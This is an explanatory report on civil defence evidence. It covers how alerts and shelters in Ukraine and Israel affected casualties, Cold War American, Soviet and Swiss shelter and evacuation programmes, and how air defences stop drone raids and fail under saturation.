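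The study's evidence that alerts made people move is much stronger than its evidence that they reduced casualties. The timing of alerts was close to random for the people who received them, but how much people moved was not. Places where people moved more may also have had better shelters or lighter attacks, in which case the estimate would overstate how many casualties the alerts prevented. It's reasonable to accept that the alerts prevented many casualties without putting much weight on the exact share.

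### Alert fatigue

People's response to alerts in Ukraine weakened over the six months. Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated that 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. After testing several other explanations, they called the decline alert fatigue.

Finding shelter closer to home does not seem to explain why people moved less after later alerts. Phones also dropped in altitude after early alerts, as people headed underground, and this effect had faded to roughly zero by the summer. Wider use of the "rule of two walls", which means staying indoors with at least two walls between oneself and the street, does not seem to explain the decline either. It was almost the same for phones that were away from home or already on the move, whose owners could not easily follow the rule. People did not respond better where fewer of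 the recent alerts had been false. The decline was steepest where people had recently spent the most time under alert.

The false-alarm test leaves some doubt because an alert covers a whole region, so even when a missile arrives, the alert is a false alarm for nearly everyone who hears it. After a hundred nights of alerts, a person who stays in bed may be tired of them or may have judged, fairly accurately, that the risk on any one night is small. Either way, the response can recover. It was about 50 per cent stronger when the government had also issued a special nationwide warning, for instance around Independence Day, and it was stronger near the front line. People seem to respond to how dangerous they think the attack is, as well as to the siren.

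Later evidence from Israel is thinner but points to the same difficulty. The Home Front Command, the military body in charge of civil defence, recorded more than 13,000 sirens nationwide on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran and 2,400 to 4,000 a day soon afterwards, according to Ynet's *Want to take a shower?*. The Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute's *Public Preferences and Protective Measures during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people near the end of the 40-day war. About two-thirds followed the official guidance on when to leave shelter, with lower compliance among Arab and ultra-Orthodox Israelis. The remaining third is a large share, though a single survey can't show whether people had become less careful.

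Israel has tried to make its warnings more useful by issuing them in two stages. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that in 2026 a general alert came 10 to 20 minutes before a threat and a siren about 90 seconds before, and that the Home Front Command credited this procedure with saving lives. The early alert gives people who walk slowly time to set out for shelter, but it can go wrong. Residents of a building in Be'er Sheva told Human Rights Watch (2025) that in June 2025 they received an early alert and then a message that the danger had passed. A new alert came about a minute before a missile hit the building and killed four people.

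Governments sometimes withhold early warning. Israel's Home Front Command expects to give the public no notice before another war with Iran starts, because a warning would compromise secrecy, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever* (2026). Iran took 18 hours to fire its first missile in 2025 and under three hours in 2026.

### Israel's safe rooms

Since 1992, Israeli law has required new homes to include a protected space, usually a mamad, a reinforced room inside the apartment (Shvartsur and Savitsky, 2024, *Civilians under missile attack*). These rooms protect people from fragments and the effects of a nearby hit. The Jerusalem Post reports that reliably withstanding a direct hit by a ballistic missile with a half-ton warhead would take concrete three metres thick, which neither safe rooms nor public shelters have. Benny Brosh, a former chief engineer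 of the Home Front Command, told the newspaper that building every home to that standard would be far too expensive, and called the choice "a type of risk management".

Several missile strikes on Israel show how safe rooms can protect people. In June 2025, a missile directly hit a safe room in Petah Tikva and killed two people inside, but people in the safe rooms above and below were unharmed (Fabian, 2025, *Army says safe rooms still best against Iranian missiles*). In Tamra, an Arab city in the north, a missile exploded on the roof of a family house. One daughter survived in the safe room on the second floor, while her mother, two sisters and aunt died on the third. She was also further from the blast, so the safe room may not be the only reason she survived.

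On 1 March 2026 a missile hit a public shelter in Beit Shemesh and killed nine people. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, cites a report that two of them were inside, one at the entrance and six outside. The army's first inquiry found that most people inside had survived and that the shelter met the official standard, according to a news report collected by Airwars.

### Why "most of the dead were outside" is not enough

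By 16 June 2025, three days into that year's war, the Home Front Command had counted 24 civilians killed, most of them outside protected spaces, Israel National News reported. Judging whether shelters saved lives also requires knowing how many people were inside and outside protected spaces. If hardly anyone had gone to a shelter, most of the dead would have been outside even if shelters gave no protection.

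Suppose that the two people whose deaths in a safe room the Home Front Command confirmed were the only ones to die inside, so that the other 22 died outside. Suppose also that 85 per cent of the people under fire were sheltered. For every 100 people under fire:

risk outside ÷ risk inside = (22 ÷ 15) ÷ (2 ÷ 85) ≈ 62

On these assumptions, a person outside was about 60 times as likely to die. This ratio depends heavily on the share of people assumed to be sheltered. It also depends on the number of deaths inside, and The Jerusalem Post later reported that four people, not two, had died in safe rooms in Petah Tikva.

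| Share of people sheltered (assumed) | Relative risk outside, if 2 of the 24 died inside | Relative risk outside, if 4 of the 24 died inside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 5 |
| 67% | 22 | 10 |
| 85% | 62 | 28 |
| 95% | 209 | 95 |

The 85 per cent figure is probably too high if "sheltered" means in a proper protected space, since only 67 per cent of Israelis had access to protection in 2026, according to Home Front Command figures in Israel Hayom. A factor of 10 to 30 seems a better guess than 60. Even that may overstate how well the rooms protect people, because those who don't reach shelter include many old and ill people, who are more likely to die of any injury. The count also excludes the later Be'er Sheva strike, which killed people who had a safe room at home.

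In the 2025 war, 550 missiles killed 31 people, 30 civilians and an off-duty soldier, and 36 of the missiles struck populated areas, according to Israeli military figures cited by Human Rights Watch. In 2026 the military counted 24 dead on the home front up to the ceasefire, 21 of them killed by Iranian missiles, The Jerusalem Post reported. The lower toll does not by itself show that civil defence had improved. The newspaper noted that Israel's air defences were better, the United States took a larger part in the war, and Iran fired more than 60 per cent of its missiles at other countries.

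The weapons had also changed. According to Home Front Command figures in Israel Hayom, 72 per cent of the Iranian missiles in 2026 scattered small bombs, most with about three kilograms of explosive. These bombs killed seven people, none of them in a protected space. If half the population had been sheltered and shelters made no difference, the chance of all seven dying outside would have been 1 in 128, assuming the deaths were independent. In Petah Tikva, one such bomb hit a safe room directly, and the babysitter and children inside survived. Safe rooms are therefore most reliable against small warheads. A long-range attack drone typically carries tens of kilograms of explosive, more than these bombs but less than a large missile warhead, so people in safe rooms should be more likely to survive a drone raid than a raid by ballistic missiles with large warheads.

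### Unequal access and the cost of running for shelter

Shelters protect only people who have one nearby. Germany gave its foreign and slave labourers covered trenches that offered little or no protection from a direct hit, and kept the better shelters for others. In Israel, access also differs between social groups, though for different reasons. Human Rights Watch reports that about 46 per cent of Palestinian residents of Israel live in housing without standard protection, against 26 per cent of the whole population. Tamra, with 37,000 people, has no public shelter. More than 90,000 Bedouin have no access to shelters in the Negev desert communities where they live, which the state does not recognise.

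One cause is planning law. Owners can't legally add a safe room to a house built without a permit, and permits are very hard to get in Arab towns, according to a report quoted by Airwars. The government paid for 1,500 new shelters in one year, but an Israeli civil rights group found that most went to the mainly Jewish cities around Tel Aviv, The Jewish Independent reported. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *"Operation Roaring Lion" Survey*, 17.6 per cent of Jews and 3 per cent of Arabs felt protected from Iranian attacks to a very large extent. The Home Front Command expects that giving everyone protection will take 33 years.

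People can be injured or killed on the way to shelter. *Falls and Injuries After Heading to a Bomb Shelter* (Palatchi Oldak, Trior Simonovich et al., 2026) covers 174 patients whom one Haifa hospital treated for such falls between October 2024 and June 2025. Sixty had fractures and 30 needed surgery. Nearly nine in ten had fallen at home. Haifa had 107 alerts in that period, so the hospital treated about 1.6 of these patients per alert on average. Airwars (2026) reports that a 102-year-old man died in March 2026 after falling on the stairs during a raid.

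Sheltering is still beneficial despite these injuries, and the hospital study can't show how common they are because it did not include people who reached shelter safely. But every alert brings a risk of injury, including the many that no explosion follows. A safe room inside the flat shortens the journey, though clear, well-lit corridors also matter because most of the patients fell indoors.

### Weapons that seek people out

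All this evidence concerns weapons aimed at places rather than individual people. A missile aimed at a city hits a particular shelter only by chance, so going indoors and staying there greatly improves a person's odds of survival. A small drone with a camera can follow someone to a shelter's door, wait outside or fly in through an opening. If AI lets many such drones choose their own targets, shelters may be hit directly far more often than they would be by chance.

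The nearest precedent is the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which was carried out by people and is the subject of the casualty study *Emergency Care Needs in an Asymmetric Conflict*. Gunmen killed people who had taken refuge in rocket shelters, which were built to stop fragments and could become traps when attackers came on foot. Small drones carry much less explosive than a missile, so a closed concrete room might still protect people from them, but none of the studies of Germany, Ukraine or Israel tested this. The Ukrainian results are also hard to apply to drone attacks. Van Dijcke and colleagues found that casualties fell when people moved quickly after an alert, but if drones target people in the open, running to a shelter could be the most dangerous part of the raid.

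## Did Cold War civil defence work?

Cold War civil defence was never tested by a nuclear attack, so nobody can say for certain whether it would have worked. Studies from the time suggest that evacuation and fallout shelters could have saved tens of millions of people in some wars, if leaders gave the order several days ahead and the enemy did not target the evacuees. The United States was not ready to do this. The Soviet Union had a much larger programme but never rehearsed its main measure at full scale.

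The enemy's choice of targets would have mattered more in a nuclear war than it did in Hamburg or Petah Tikva, where weapons hit particular shelters by chance. A nuclear planner could study where the other side meant to shelter its people and aim accordingly.

### Why American plans kept changing

Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test. Early planners treated the atomic bomb as a larger version of the bombs of the Second World War. Children learned to "duck and cover" from a cartoon turtle called Bert, as the National Park Service's *Civil Defense Through Eisenhower* recounts. Officials also proposed blast shelters, but Congress and the White House thought them far too expensive. The shelters would also have gone out of date, since more powerful bombs would have required deeper ones.

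In 1953 the Eisenhower administration turned to evacuation. It expected radar to detect Soviet bombers several hours before they reached their targets, which would give people time to drive out of the cities in orderly waves.

By early 1954 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs, which made short evacuations useless. That March an American test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what scientists had predicted. Its fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the air and the wind carries for hundreds of miles, caused deaths and illness among islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for the US Senate, explains why fallout upset the whole civil defence plan. Planners had assumed that the undamaged parts of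 the country would help the cities under attack. But fallout might force people in those parts to stay under cover for weeks, and nobody could predict where it would land.

Intercontinental missiles then cut the warning time so far that nobody could evacuate a city after a radar alert, which left fallout shelters as the remaining option. Earth and concrete weaken radiation, and the radiation fades quickly. *Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies* (Romm, 1966), a printed speech by a senior civil defence official, gives the rule of thumb that the intensity falls by 90 per cent with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two days it is a hundredth of its one-hour level, and after two weeks a thousandth. Someone who spends those two weeks behind thick walls avoids most of the dose.

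Romm also explained why every district needed shelters. His analysts simulated the same attack with the winds of a spring day and of an autumn day. Fallout covered about the same total area each time, but in different places.

Eisenhower refused to pay for a national shelter system, partly because of the cost and partly because he feared it would turn the country into a "garrison state". After the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy proposed surveying existing buildings for shelter space and stocking it, subsidising shelters in new buildings, and building public shelters where they were lacking. Only the survey and stocking went ahead. By 1971 officials had marked about 118,000 buildings as shelters.

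In the mid-1970s planners returned to evacuation, this time intending to finish it before any launch. Under "crisis relocation", people would leave likely targets for rural "host" towns as a confrontation worsened. In the early 1980s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) planned to move 145 million people from 450 areas, according to Garcia's *The Civil Defense Solution*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper. The plan needed days of notice, and FEMA was counting on the Soviets to provide it by evacuating their own cities before attacking.

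### The American programme in practice

The US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense", although it found that the country had more than enough shelter spaces for everybody, a vast road network, and large stocks of food and medicine.

One reason was that some parts were in place while others had decayed or never existed. A shelter can't keep people alive without water, and an evacuation saves fewer people if the host town lacks shelter and supplies. The food the government bought for shelters in the early 1960s had expired. Garcia reported that officials sent the biscuits to famine victims in Bangladesh in 1975 and threw out the other stores. OTA also blamed rapid technological change, tight budgets and moral doubts about civil defence for the shifts in federal policy and the "endless reorganization" of the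 responsible agencies.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found much the same five years later. According to GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984), officials had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 basic relocation plans they needed. They had started with areas near military bases and given little attention to big cities, where plans could save the most lives. Of 3,063 emergency operating centres, 2,713 did not meet FEMA's standards. The auditors visited 11 radio stations that were supposed to keep broadcasting through an attack, and all 11 had faults such as missing fuel or poor fallout protection.

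Most local governments were willing to share information with the planners but did little to turn the plans into working procedures. A few refused outright. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the plan was for about 100,000 people to travel 100 miles to Greenfield, a town of 20,000, over some 60 hours. Those without cars would take a shuttle train. The city council rejected the plan and declared that the only protection from nuclear war was for countries to give up the weapons. FEMA's spokesman answered that the alternative was to do nothing and let people die needlessly. By June 1982, 39 local governments had rejected crisis relocation, a small number compared with the thousands FEMA needed.

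### The Soviet and Swiss programmes

Soviet civil defence belonged to the Ministry of Defence and had over 100,000 full-time staff in the late 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), a declassified memorandum, put the number at about 150,000. Training was compulsory for all citizens. The programme protected leaders first, then essential workers, then everybody else. A 1978 CIA study that OTA summarised found blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and for 12 to 24 per cent of the workforce at key plants.

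In 1984 the Soviet Union could shelter about 11 per cent of its urban population, and the CIA expected that share to barely grow in ten years, so most ordinary city dwellers would have had to leave. An evacuation might have involved 92 million people from 331 cities. Planners had assigned each city resident to an area on the collective farms, and each farmer had a list of the people he was to receive. The 1978 study estimated that most cities could be emptied in two or three days and the largest within a week.

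Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, a US Army War College paper, gave reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities. It had never practised a full evacuation of a major city or held several evacuation exercises at once. Most railways had a single track, few families owned cars, and mud or snow closed many roads for part of the year. About 17 million people would have to walk 30 miles carrying two weeks of food and water, then dig their own shelters. The CIA said that ordinary citizens paid little attention to civil defence lectures and treated the exercises as social occasions, though it thought most would obey orders in a crisis.

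Switzerland put shelters in the buildings where people lived, so they did not have to travel to reach one. Under rules that date from 1963, most new residential buildings had to include a shelter, usually a concrete room in the basement with a blast door, an emergency exit and filtered ventilation. Property owners paid most of the cost. Swissinfo's *Bunkers for all* reports that by 2006 the country had places for 114 per cent of its population, against roughly 81 per cent in Sweden and 70 per cent in Finland. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection says the country is still close to its goal of a place for every resident, though some inner cities and outlying areas fall short.

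Swiss households use their basement shelters as cellars and workshops in peacetime, so owners have up to five days to make them ready. That is far too slow for a surprise missile attack, although a concrete cellar would give some protection immediately. The largest Swiss project, a motorway tunnel at Lucerne meant to hold 20,000 people, had 350-tonne doors that did not close properly, and its builders had given little thought to how so many people would live together. The small basement shelters are simpler, and households can enter them without anyone's permission.

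### How many lives would evacuation have saved?

American analysts estimated how many Soviet citizens would survive a nuclear war. A 1977 study at the aircraft maker Boeing assumed that people would walk out of the cities for a day and spread over a circle with a radius of about 30 miles. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) published an analysis in 1978. The table gives the Boeing and ACDA estimates as OTA reported them, with Boeing's percentages converted to numbers of people using a Soviet population of about 262 million.

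| Analysts | What the Soviets do | What the Americans do | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Walk out for a day, dig no shelters | Attack as planned | 27% (about 71 million) |
| Boeing | Walk out for a day, dig shelters | Attack as planned | 4% (about 10 million) |
| Boeing | Complete the official evacuation, no fallout protection | Attack as planned | 8% (about 21 million) |
| Boeing | Complete the official evacuation, build hasty shelters | Attack as planned | 2% (about 5 million) |
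| ACDA | Evacuate | Do not aim at evacuees | 25 to 35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuate | Aim at evacuees | About 50 million |
| ACDA | Complete the evacuation | Use reserve weapons on evacuees and explode weapons at ground level, which adds fallout | 70 to 85 million |

In Boeing's first two cases, the same people walk the same distance, but digging shelters cuts deaths by a factor of almost seven. Fallout protection was therefore crucial, but analysts disagreed about how many people would have it. ACDA assumed that a third to two-thirds of evacuees would have little. More optimistic analysts pointed to tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which American families given tools and instructions built adequate shelters in 24 to 36 hours. Both could be right, since families could build shelters during a two-week crisis but not if war started by mistake on a winter night.

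The analysts also disagreed about whether Soviet officials could carry out their plans, and whether the survivors could live afterwards. ACDA thought the ruined economy could not support many of the evacuees. The CIA later estimated that the Soviets would suffer at least 162 million casualties (dead and injured) with little or no civil defence, and at least 30 million with full sheltering and evacuation. For the lower figure, the CIA assumed that the Soviets mobilised early and struck first. The estimate covered blast, radiation and about six weeks of fallout, but not hunger or disease.

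### When the attacker adapts

The most important disagreement was about how the Americans would behave. Boeing got its low figures by assuming they would keep to their original plan after the cities had emptied, while ACDA got its highest figure by assuming they would notice where the people had gone and try to kill them.

Suppose that an attacker has ten weapons, each of which would kill 100,000 people in city A or 80,000 in city B. If all ten fall on A, a million people die. Shelters in A that cut the toll to 20,000 per weapon would reduce deaths by 80 per cent, to 200,000, if the attacker still aimed at A. If the attacker switched to B, 800,000 people would die, a reduction of only 20 per cent. Equally good shelters in both cities would limit deaths to at most 200,000 wherever the weapons fell. Besides being fairer, universal coverage of the Swiss kind leaves the attacker no unprotected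 city to switch to.

Some kinds of protection are harder to defeat than others. The *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, a declassified study by several US agencies in the Carter years, concluded that an attacker could overcome strengthened buildings by using more or different weapons against them. Spreading people out works better because it multiplies the places to hit. The agencies estimated how many Americans would survive the immediate effects of a major war in the mid-1980s:

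| | Enemy does not target people | Enemy targets people |
|---|---|---|
| Population stays in place | 35–65% | 25–40% |
| Population evacuates | 60–90% | 50–70% |

On these figures, targeting the evacuees would cancel only part of the benefit of evacuation. The ranges are wide and are based on a successful evacuation with about a week's warning. Even with these limits, they suggest that ACDA was right to allow for retargeting, but that evacuation would still have helped.

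An attacker who retargets weapons at evacuees also has fewer left for military targets such as missile bases. Weinstein noted that declared American policy was not to target the Soviet population as such, so emptying the cities would do little to stop the retaliation that mattered to Soviet leaders. A terrorist group trying to kill as many people as possible would have no such reason to spare evacuees.

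Attackers can adapt over years as well as hours. In 1986 the CIA expected a war in 1992 to cause more Soviet casualties than one in 1984, even with continued shelter building, because American forces were improving faster than shelters were spreading.

### False security and deterrence

Critics argued that civil defence was worse than useless. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking each other largely because neither could expect to survive the retaliation. If leaders came to believe that shelters and evacuation would keep their losses tolerable, they might take more risks. Evacuation could also be dangerous, since it might look like preparation for a first strike and tempt the other side to fire first. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders would probably delay evacuation for this reason and because of the economic disruption. Weinstein added that a Soviet evacuation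 would put American bombers, submarines and missiles on alert, making the retaliation worse.

The Reagan administration's plans drew ridicule too. Time's *Dig a Hole* described many of FEMA's ideas as starkly irrational. Dissent's *The Lie of "Crisis Relocation"* linked the plan to a provocative nuclear strategy and claimed that virtually all scientists and doctors had dismissed relocation as unreasonable. The Oak Ridge experiments on family shelters suggest that this overstated the consensus.

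Supporters had several answers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in *The New Case for Civil Defense* that if only the Soviet Union could protect its people, its leaders might think they would survive a war, so matching programmes would make war less likely. Others compared civil defence to insurance, which a government should buy according to how bad the damage could be, how likely it is and what the cover costs. This argument holds even if civil defence does not strengthen deterrence. Weinstein wanted a modest evacuation plan because he expected Americans to flee the cities in a crisis whatever the government did, and thought some planning would reduce the chaos. He doubted that a large programme of blast shelters was worth the money.

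The objection that civil defence creates false security assumes that leaders overestimate their protection. American officials could hardly have done so with their own programme. Most US intelligence agencies thought Soviet leaders saw theirs as credible and advantageous but had many doubts about carrying it out. The State Department's analysts saw no sign that the Soviets expected it to make more than a marginal difference. Neither assessment has Soviet leaders thinking they could get through a nuclear war with few losses, so the objection seems weak in this case. The danger that an evacuation could look like preparation for attack is harder to dismiss, because the other side would have to interpret it within hours. The insurance argument holds up best, but only for a programme that would work when needed, and the auditors' findings show that the American one probably would not have.

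### What can an untested programme show?

The absence of a nuclear war is not evidence that civil defence helped to prevent one or that it was a waste, and it does not show how many people the plans would have saved. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) declined to say whether a large programme would have made a big or a marginal difference, or how much it would have been worth spending.

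Some conclusions are still fairly safe. We know from physics that fallout fades and that earth and concrete reduce exposure to its radiation, and families did build shelters in the tests. It's reasonable to infer that people outside the blast zones with a good shelter, water and two weeks of food would have been much more likely to survive the first month. The evidence for the failures that OTA and GAO found is also solid, because inspectors can count missing supplies and unfinished plans in peacetime.

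Far less is known about how people would behave and about the months after an attack. No government tried to move tens of millions of people on a few days' notice, or found out how long they would stay away if no attack followed. OTA expected conditions to keep worsening for some time after the war as survivors used up their supplies, and thought this later damage could be as devastating as the explosions. Some American officials argued that a larger surviving population might exhaust supplies sooner and hinder recovery, a question that estimates of immediate survivors can't settle.

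The closest thing to a test of Soviet civil defence was the Chernobyl reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. Some Western analysts took the slow response as proof that Soviet civil defence was useless or illusory. Geist (2014), in *Political Fallout*, found a different explanation in Ukrainian archives. The civil defence organisation had urged the authorities to tell people promptly and move them out of danger, but the Communist Party and the KGB, the security service, were more worried about their own legitimacy. Early KGB reports gave the radiation at the plant as up to 1,000 microroentgens an hour, which was the most the working instruments could show and about a ten-thousandth of the real level. The evacuation of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, began only the following day. Trained staff had to wait for reluctant leaders to order even this evacuation, which was much easier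 than evacuating 331 cities before a war would have been.

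## How are drones stopped in wartime, and what happens when there are too many?

Air defences in Ukraine, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have stopped most of the long-range attack drones launched at those countries, and in some campaigns nearly all. They combine several kinds of sensor and weapon, and try to use cheap weapons on drones and keep expensive missiles for faster targets. These defences fail when more drones arrive than their crews can engage, and they can become less effective within weeks if the attacker introduces a faster model. They give much less protection to people near a front line, where pilots use small drones to hunt individuals.

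### Finding the drone and choosing a response

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, so it can find a drone in the dark, even one that transmits nothing. Its range depends heavily on height, because the Earth's curve hides a low-flying drone from a ground radar until the drone is fairly close. From an altitude of 6,000 metres, Ukraine's Swedish-supplied radar plane can track aircraft and missiles 300 to 400 kilometres away, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Some of Ukraine's ground radars reach 100 kilometres and others only 10 to 35, and together they leave much of the country uncovered.

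Other sensors fill some of the gaps. Radio receivers pick up signals between a drone and its pilot, microphones pick up the sound of the engine, and cameras let a crew confirm what they have found. Microphones and cameras work only over short distances, but they cost far less than a radar, so a country can deploy a great many.

Autonomy mostly affects detection by radio receivers. A drone that flies itself to a programmed target has no radio link to a pilot for them to detect. It still reflects radar waves and makes noise, so the other sensors work as before.

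Software then has to merge the reports into one track for each drone. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that even a large stock of interceptors is of little use without such software, because nobody can direct them all.

Next, someone must decide whether the track is hostile and which weapon to use. Russia mixes decoys with its attack drones, and a crew that fires at a decoy has one less shot for a real drone. A worse mistake is to fire at friendly aircraft, as Kuwaiti forces did early in the Iran war of 2026, when they shot down three American F-15E fighters.

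The time available to stop a drone depends on its speed. A propeller drone flying at about 180 kilometres an hour takes 33 minutes to cross the 100 kilometres that a good ground radar covers. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour would take 12 minutes.

### The weapons

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, to cut its link to the pilot or block the satellite signals it navigates by. Once the equipment is bought, each use costs only electricity. Autonomy weakens jamming more than it weakens other defences, because an autonomous drone does not need a radio link to a pilot. Some pilots now send commands through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Fox News reports that Iran has deployed these drones, which are immune to jamming. CSIS also describes a Russian-made drone with jam-resistant navigation that Iran may have used in the Gulf.

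**Guns.** Ammunition for machine guns and cannon costs far less than a missile. The guns have a short range, so each protects only one site or one stretch of a drone's route, and many crews will see no drones on a given night. Guns can still hit autonomous drones, but autonomy could help an attacker send more at once than the gunners in one place can shoot down.

**Missiles.** A guided missile can destroy a drone from far away, whether or not a pilot controls the drone, but it is expensive. CSIS puts a shot from the American Patriot system at around $4 million, and UNITED24 Media puts the system's newer PAC-3 missile at $5 million. Fighter aircraft carry smaller missiles, but these can run short. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that F-16 fighters accounted for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones his forces shot down, but that there were problems with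 the supply of the F-16s' missiles (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

**Interceptor drones** are small, fast drones that crews fly into an attacking drone or explode beside it. They typically cost $2,000 to $4,000 each, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian officials say that more than 60 per cent succeed. Ukraine made over 100,000 in 2025. They need trained crews and must be fast enough to catch the target. Autonomy can help the defender, because target-recognition software lets an interceptor finish its attack despite jamming.

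**Lasers.** A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part fails. Each shot uses only electricity, so a laser never runs out of ammunition, but the machine is expensive, and rain, fog and dust weaken the beam. The laser also has to stay on one drone for some seconds before turning to the next. If each drone takes ten seconds, a single laser can stop at most six a minute.

### How many drones get through?

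Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine in November 2026, an average of 214 a night. Raids ranged from 96 to 707 drones. These figures come from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that uses the Ukrainian air force's daily reports. Ukraine shot down 5,284 of the drones, or 82 per cent, leaving 1,137 that were not shot down.

Owl Insight seems to count only night raids, so the true total is higher. Its figures imply about 5,980 launches in October, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 long-range drones and decoys stopped that month. According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine shot down about 220 in September and October 2022 combined.

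The 82 per cent average combines very different rates for different types of drone. Ukraine shot down 73 per cent of the jet-powered drones in November and 89 per cent of the others, according to Owl Insight. Jets made up 44 per cent of the launches but two-thirds of the drones that were not shot down.

Jets also explain much of the change in Ukraine's interception rate during the year. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale in the spring and kept up even in a week in May when Russia launched 2,500 drones. Russia then turned to jets, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's interception rate fell. In September Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of 2,730 jets, according to figures from President Zelensky that Fenbert cites.

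By the last week of November, the interception rate for jet drones had recovered to 77 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). A week later, Drapatyi gave rates of at least 80 per cent for jets and 95 to 100 per cent for propeller drones, depending on the weather. He still called the remaining 20 per cent of jets "a bloody awful situation".

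It is harder to say what share interceptor drones destroy. Broad Horizon, an online publication, credits them with over 70 per cent of the Shaheds that Ukraine destroys, but the figure is second-hand and may predate the jet-powered drones. If F-16s account for 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones destroyed, interceptors can't account for more than 60 per cent.

Israel has done better against fewer drones. Iran launched over 1,000 drones at it in the June 2025 war, and only one hit the home front, according to the Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*. The others fell short or Israel intercepted them. The drones had to fly more than 1,000 kilometres, which gave Israel and its allies hours to find them. In 2026 Iran launched over 765 more, according to an interim count in Israel National News.

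Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop than drones. Israel's official interception rate was 86 per cent in June 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025), and about 92 per cent by late March 2026, according to The New Arab. Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) gives a final count of 90 impacts from about 550 missiles, which suggests a rate closer to 84 per cent.

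The UAE, Iran's main target in the Gulf, had intercepted 1,110 of 1,184 drones by 7 March 2026, or 94 per cent, according to The National (2026). By the ceasefire of 8 April it had intercepted 2,256. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, by Fainberg and Fadlon, puts the rate consistently above 95 per cent, slightly higher than the UAE's own early figures support. Qatar faced far fewer drones but had intercepted only 24 of 39 by 3 March, according to Reuters (2026). The UAE was still intercepting Iranian drones at the end of August, according to Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026).

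All these rates come from governments at war, which have reason to look successful and can decide what to publish. Russia's defence ministry, for example, announces how many Ukrainian drones it has destroyed but not how many it has missed. Ukraine's figures include decoys, so they don't show exactly what share of the armed drones it stopped.

People can still be killed or injured when defences intercept most drones. Norsk Luftvern's *The Gulf's Baptism by Fire* (2026), a specialist blog post, notes that Gulf defences intercepted over 500 drones in 36 hours but did not prevent deaths and fires across six countries. In Ukraine, long-range drones and missiles together killed 177 civilians and injured 1,108 in October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Attacks that month also damaged the electricity system enough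 to force rolling power cuts across the country.

### The arithmetic of saturation

If 600 drones attack and the defence stops 85 per cent of them, 90 get through. This assumes that the defence can fire at every drone. If it can make only 500 attempts and 85 per cent succeed, it stops 425 drones and 175 get through. The table extends the example to other raid sizes, including the largest raid on Ukraine in November, with one attempt at each drone.

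| Drones in the raid | Get through if the defence can fire at all of them | Get through if it can make only 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 60 | 60 |
| 600 | 90 | 175 |
| 707 | 106 | 282 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 575 |

Every drone beyond the defence's limit gets through, so increasing the raid by two-thirds, from 600 drones to 1,000, more than triples the number that arrive. Good results on average nights may therefore be a poor predictor of how a defence will do on the worst one.

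In practice, stopping a drone often takes more than one interceptor. At a success rate of 60 per cent, in line with the Ukrainian figure for interceptor drones, one attempt at each of 600 drones leaves 240. A second attempt at those leaves 96, so the defence has stopped 84 per cent of the drones using 840 interceptors. With only 500 interceptors, it would stop 300 drones and let the other 300 through.

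This helps to explain why jet-powered drones are so hard to stop. A crew that misses a slow drone may have time to launch again or pass it on to the next crew. A fast drone may be gone before either can happen, so the chance of stopping it stays at the 60 per cent of a single attempt. Better interceptors would help, as would earlier detection, which gives crews time for a second try.

A national total of interception attempts also overstates what defences can do, because crews near one city can't fire at drones attacking another. Iran's missile attacks on Israel are the clearest example. In April 2024, four ballistic missiles got through to the Nevatim air base. That October, Iran fired more missiles and aimed most of them at the base, and 32 got through. Lair's *Shallow Ramparts*, a study of the June 2025 war, concludes that the October attack involved more missiles than the defences there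 could engage. Israel reduced the problem in 2025 by bombing launchers, and none of Iran's salvos in that war was as large as the one in October 2024.

### Who pays more?

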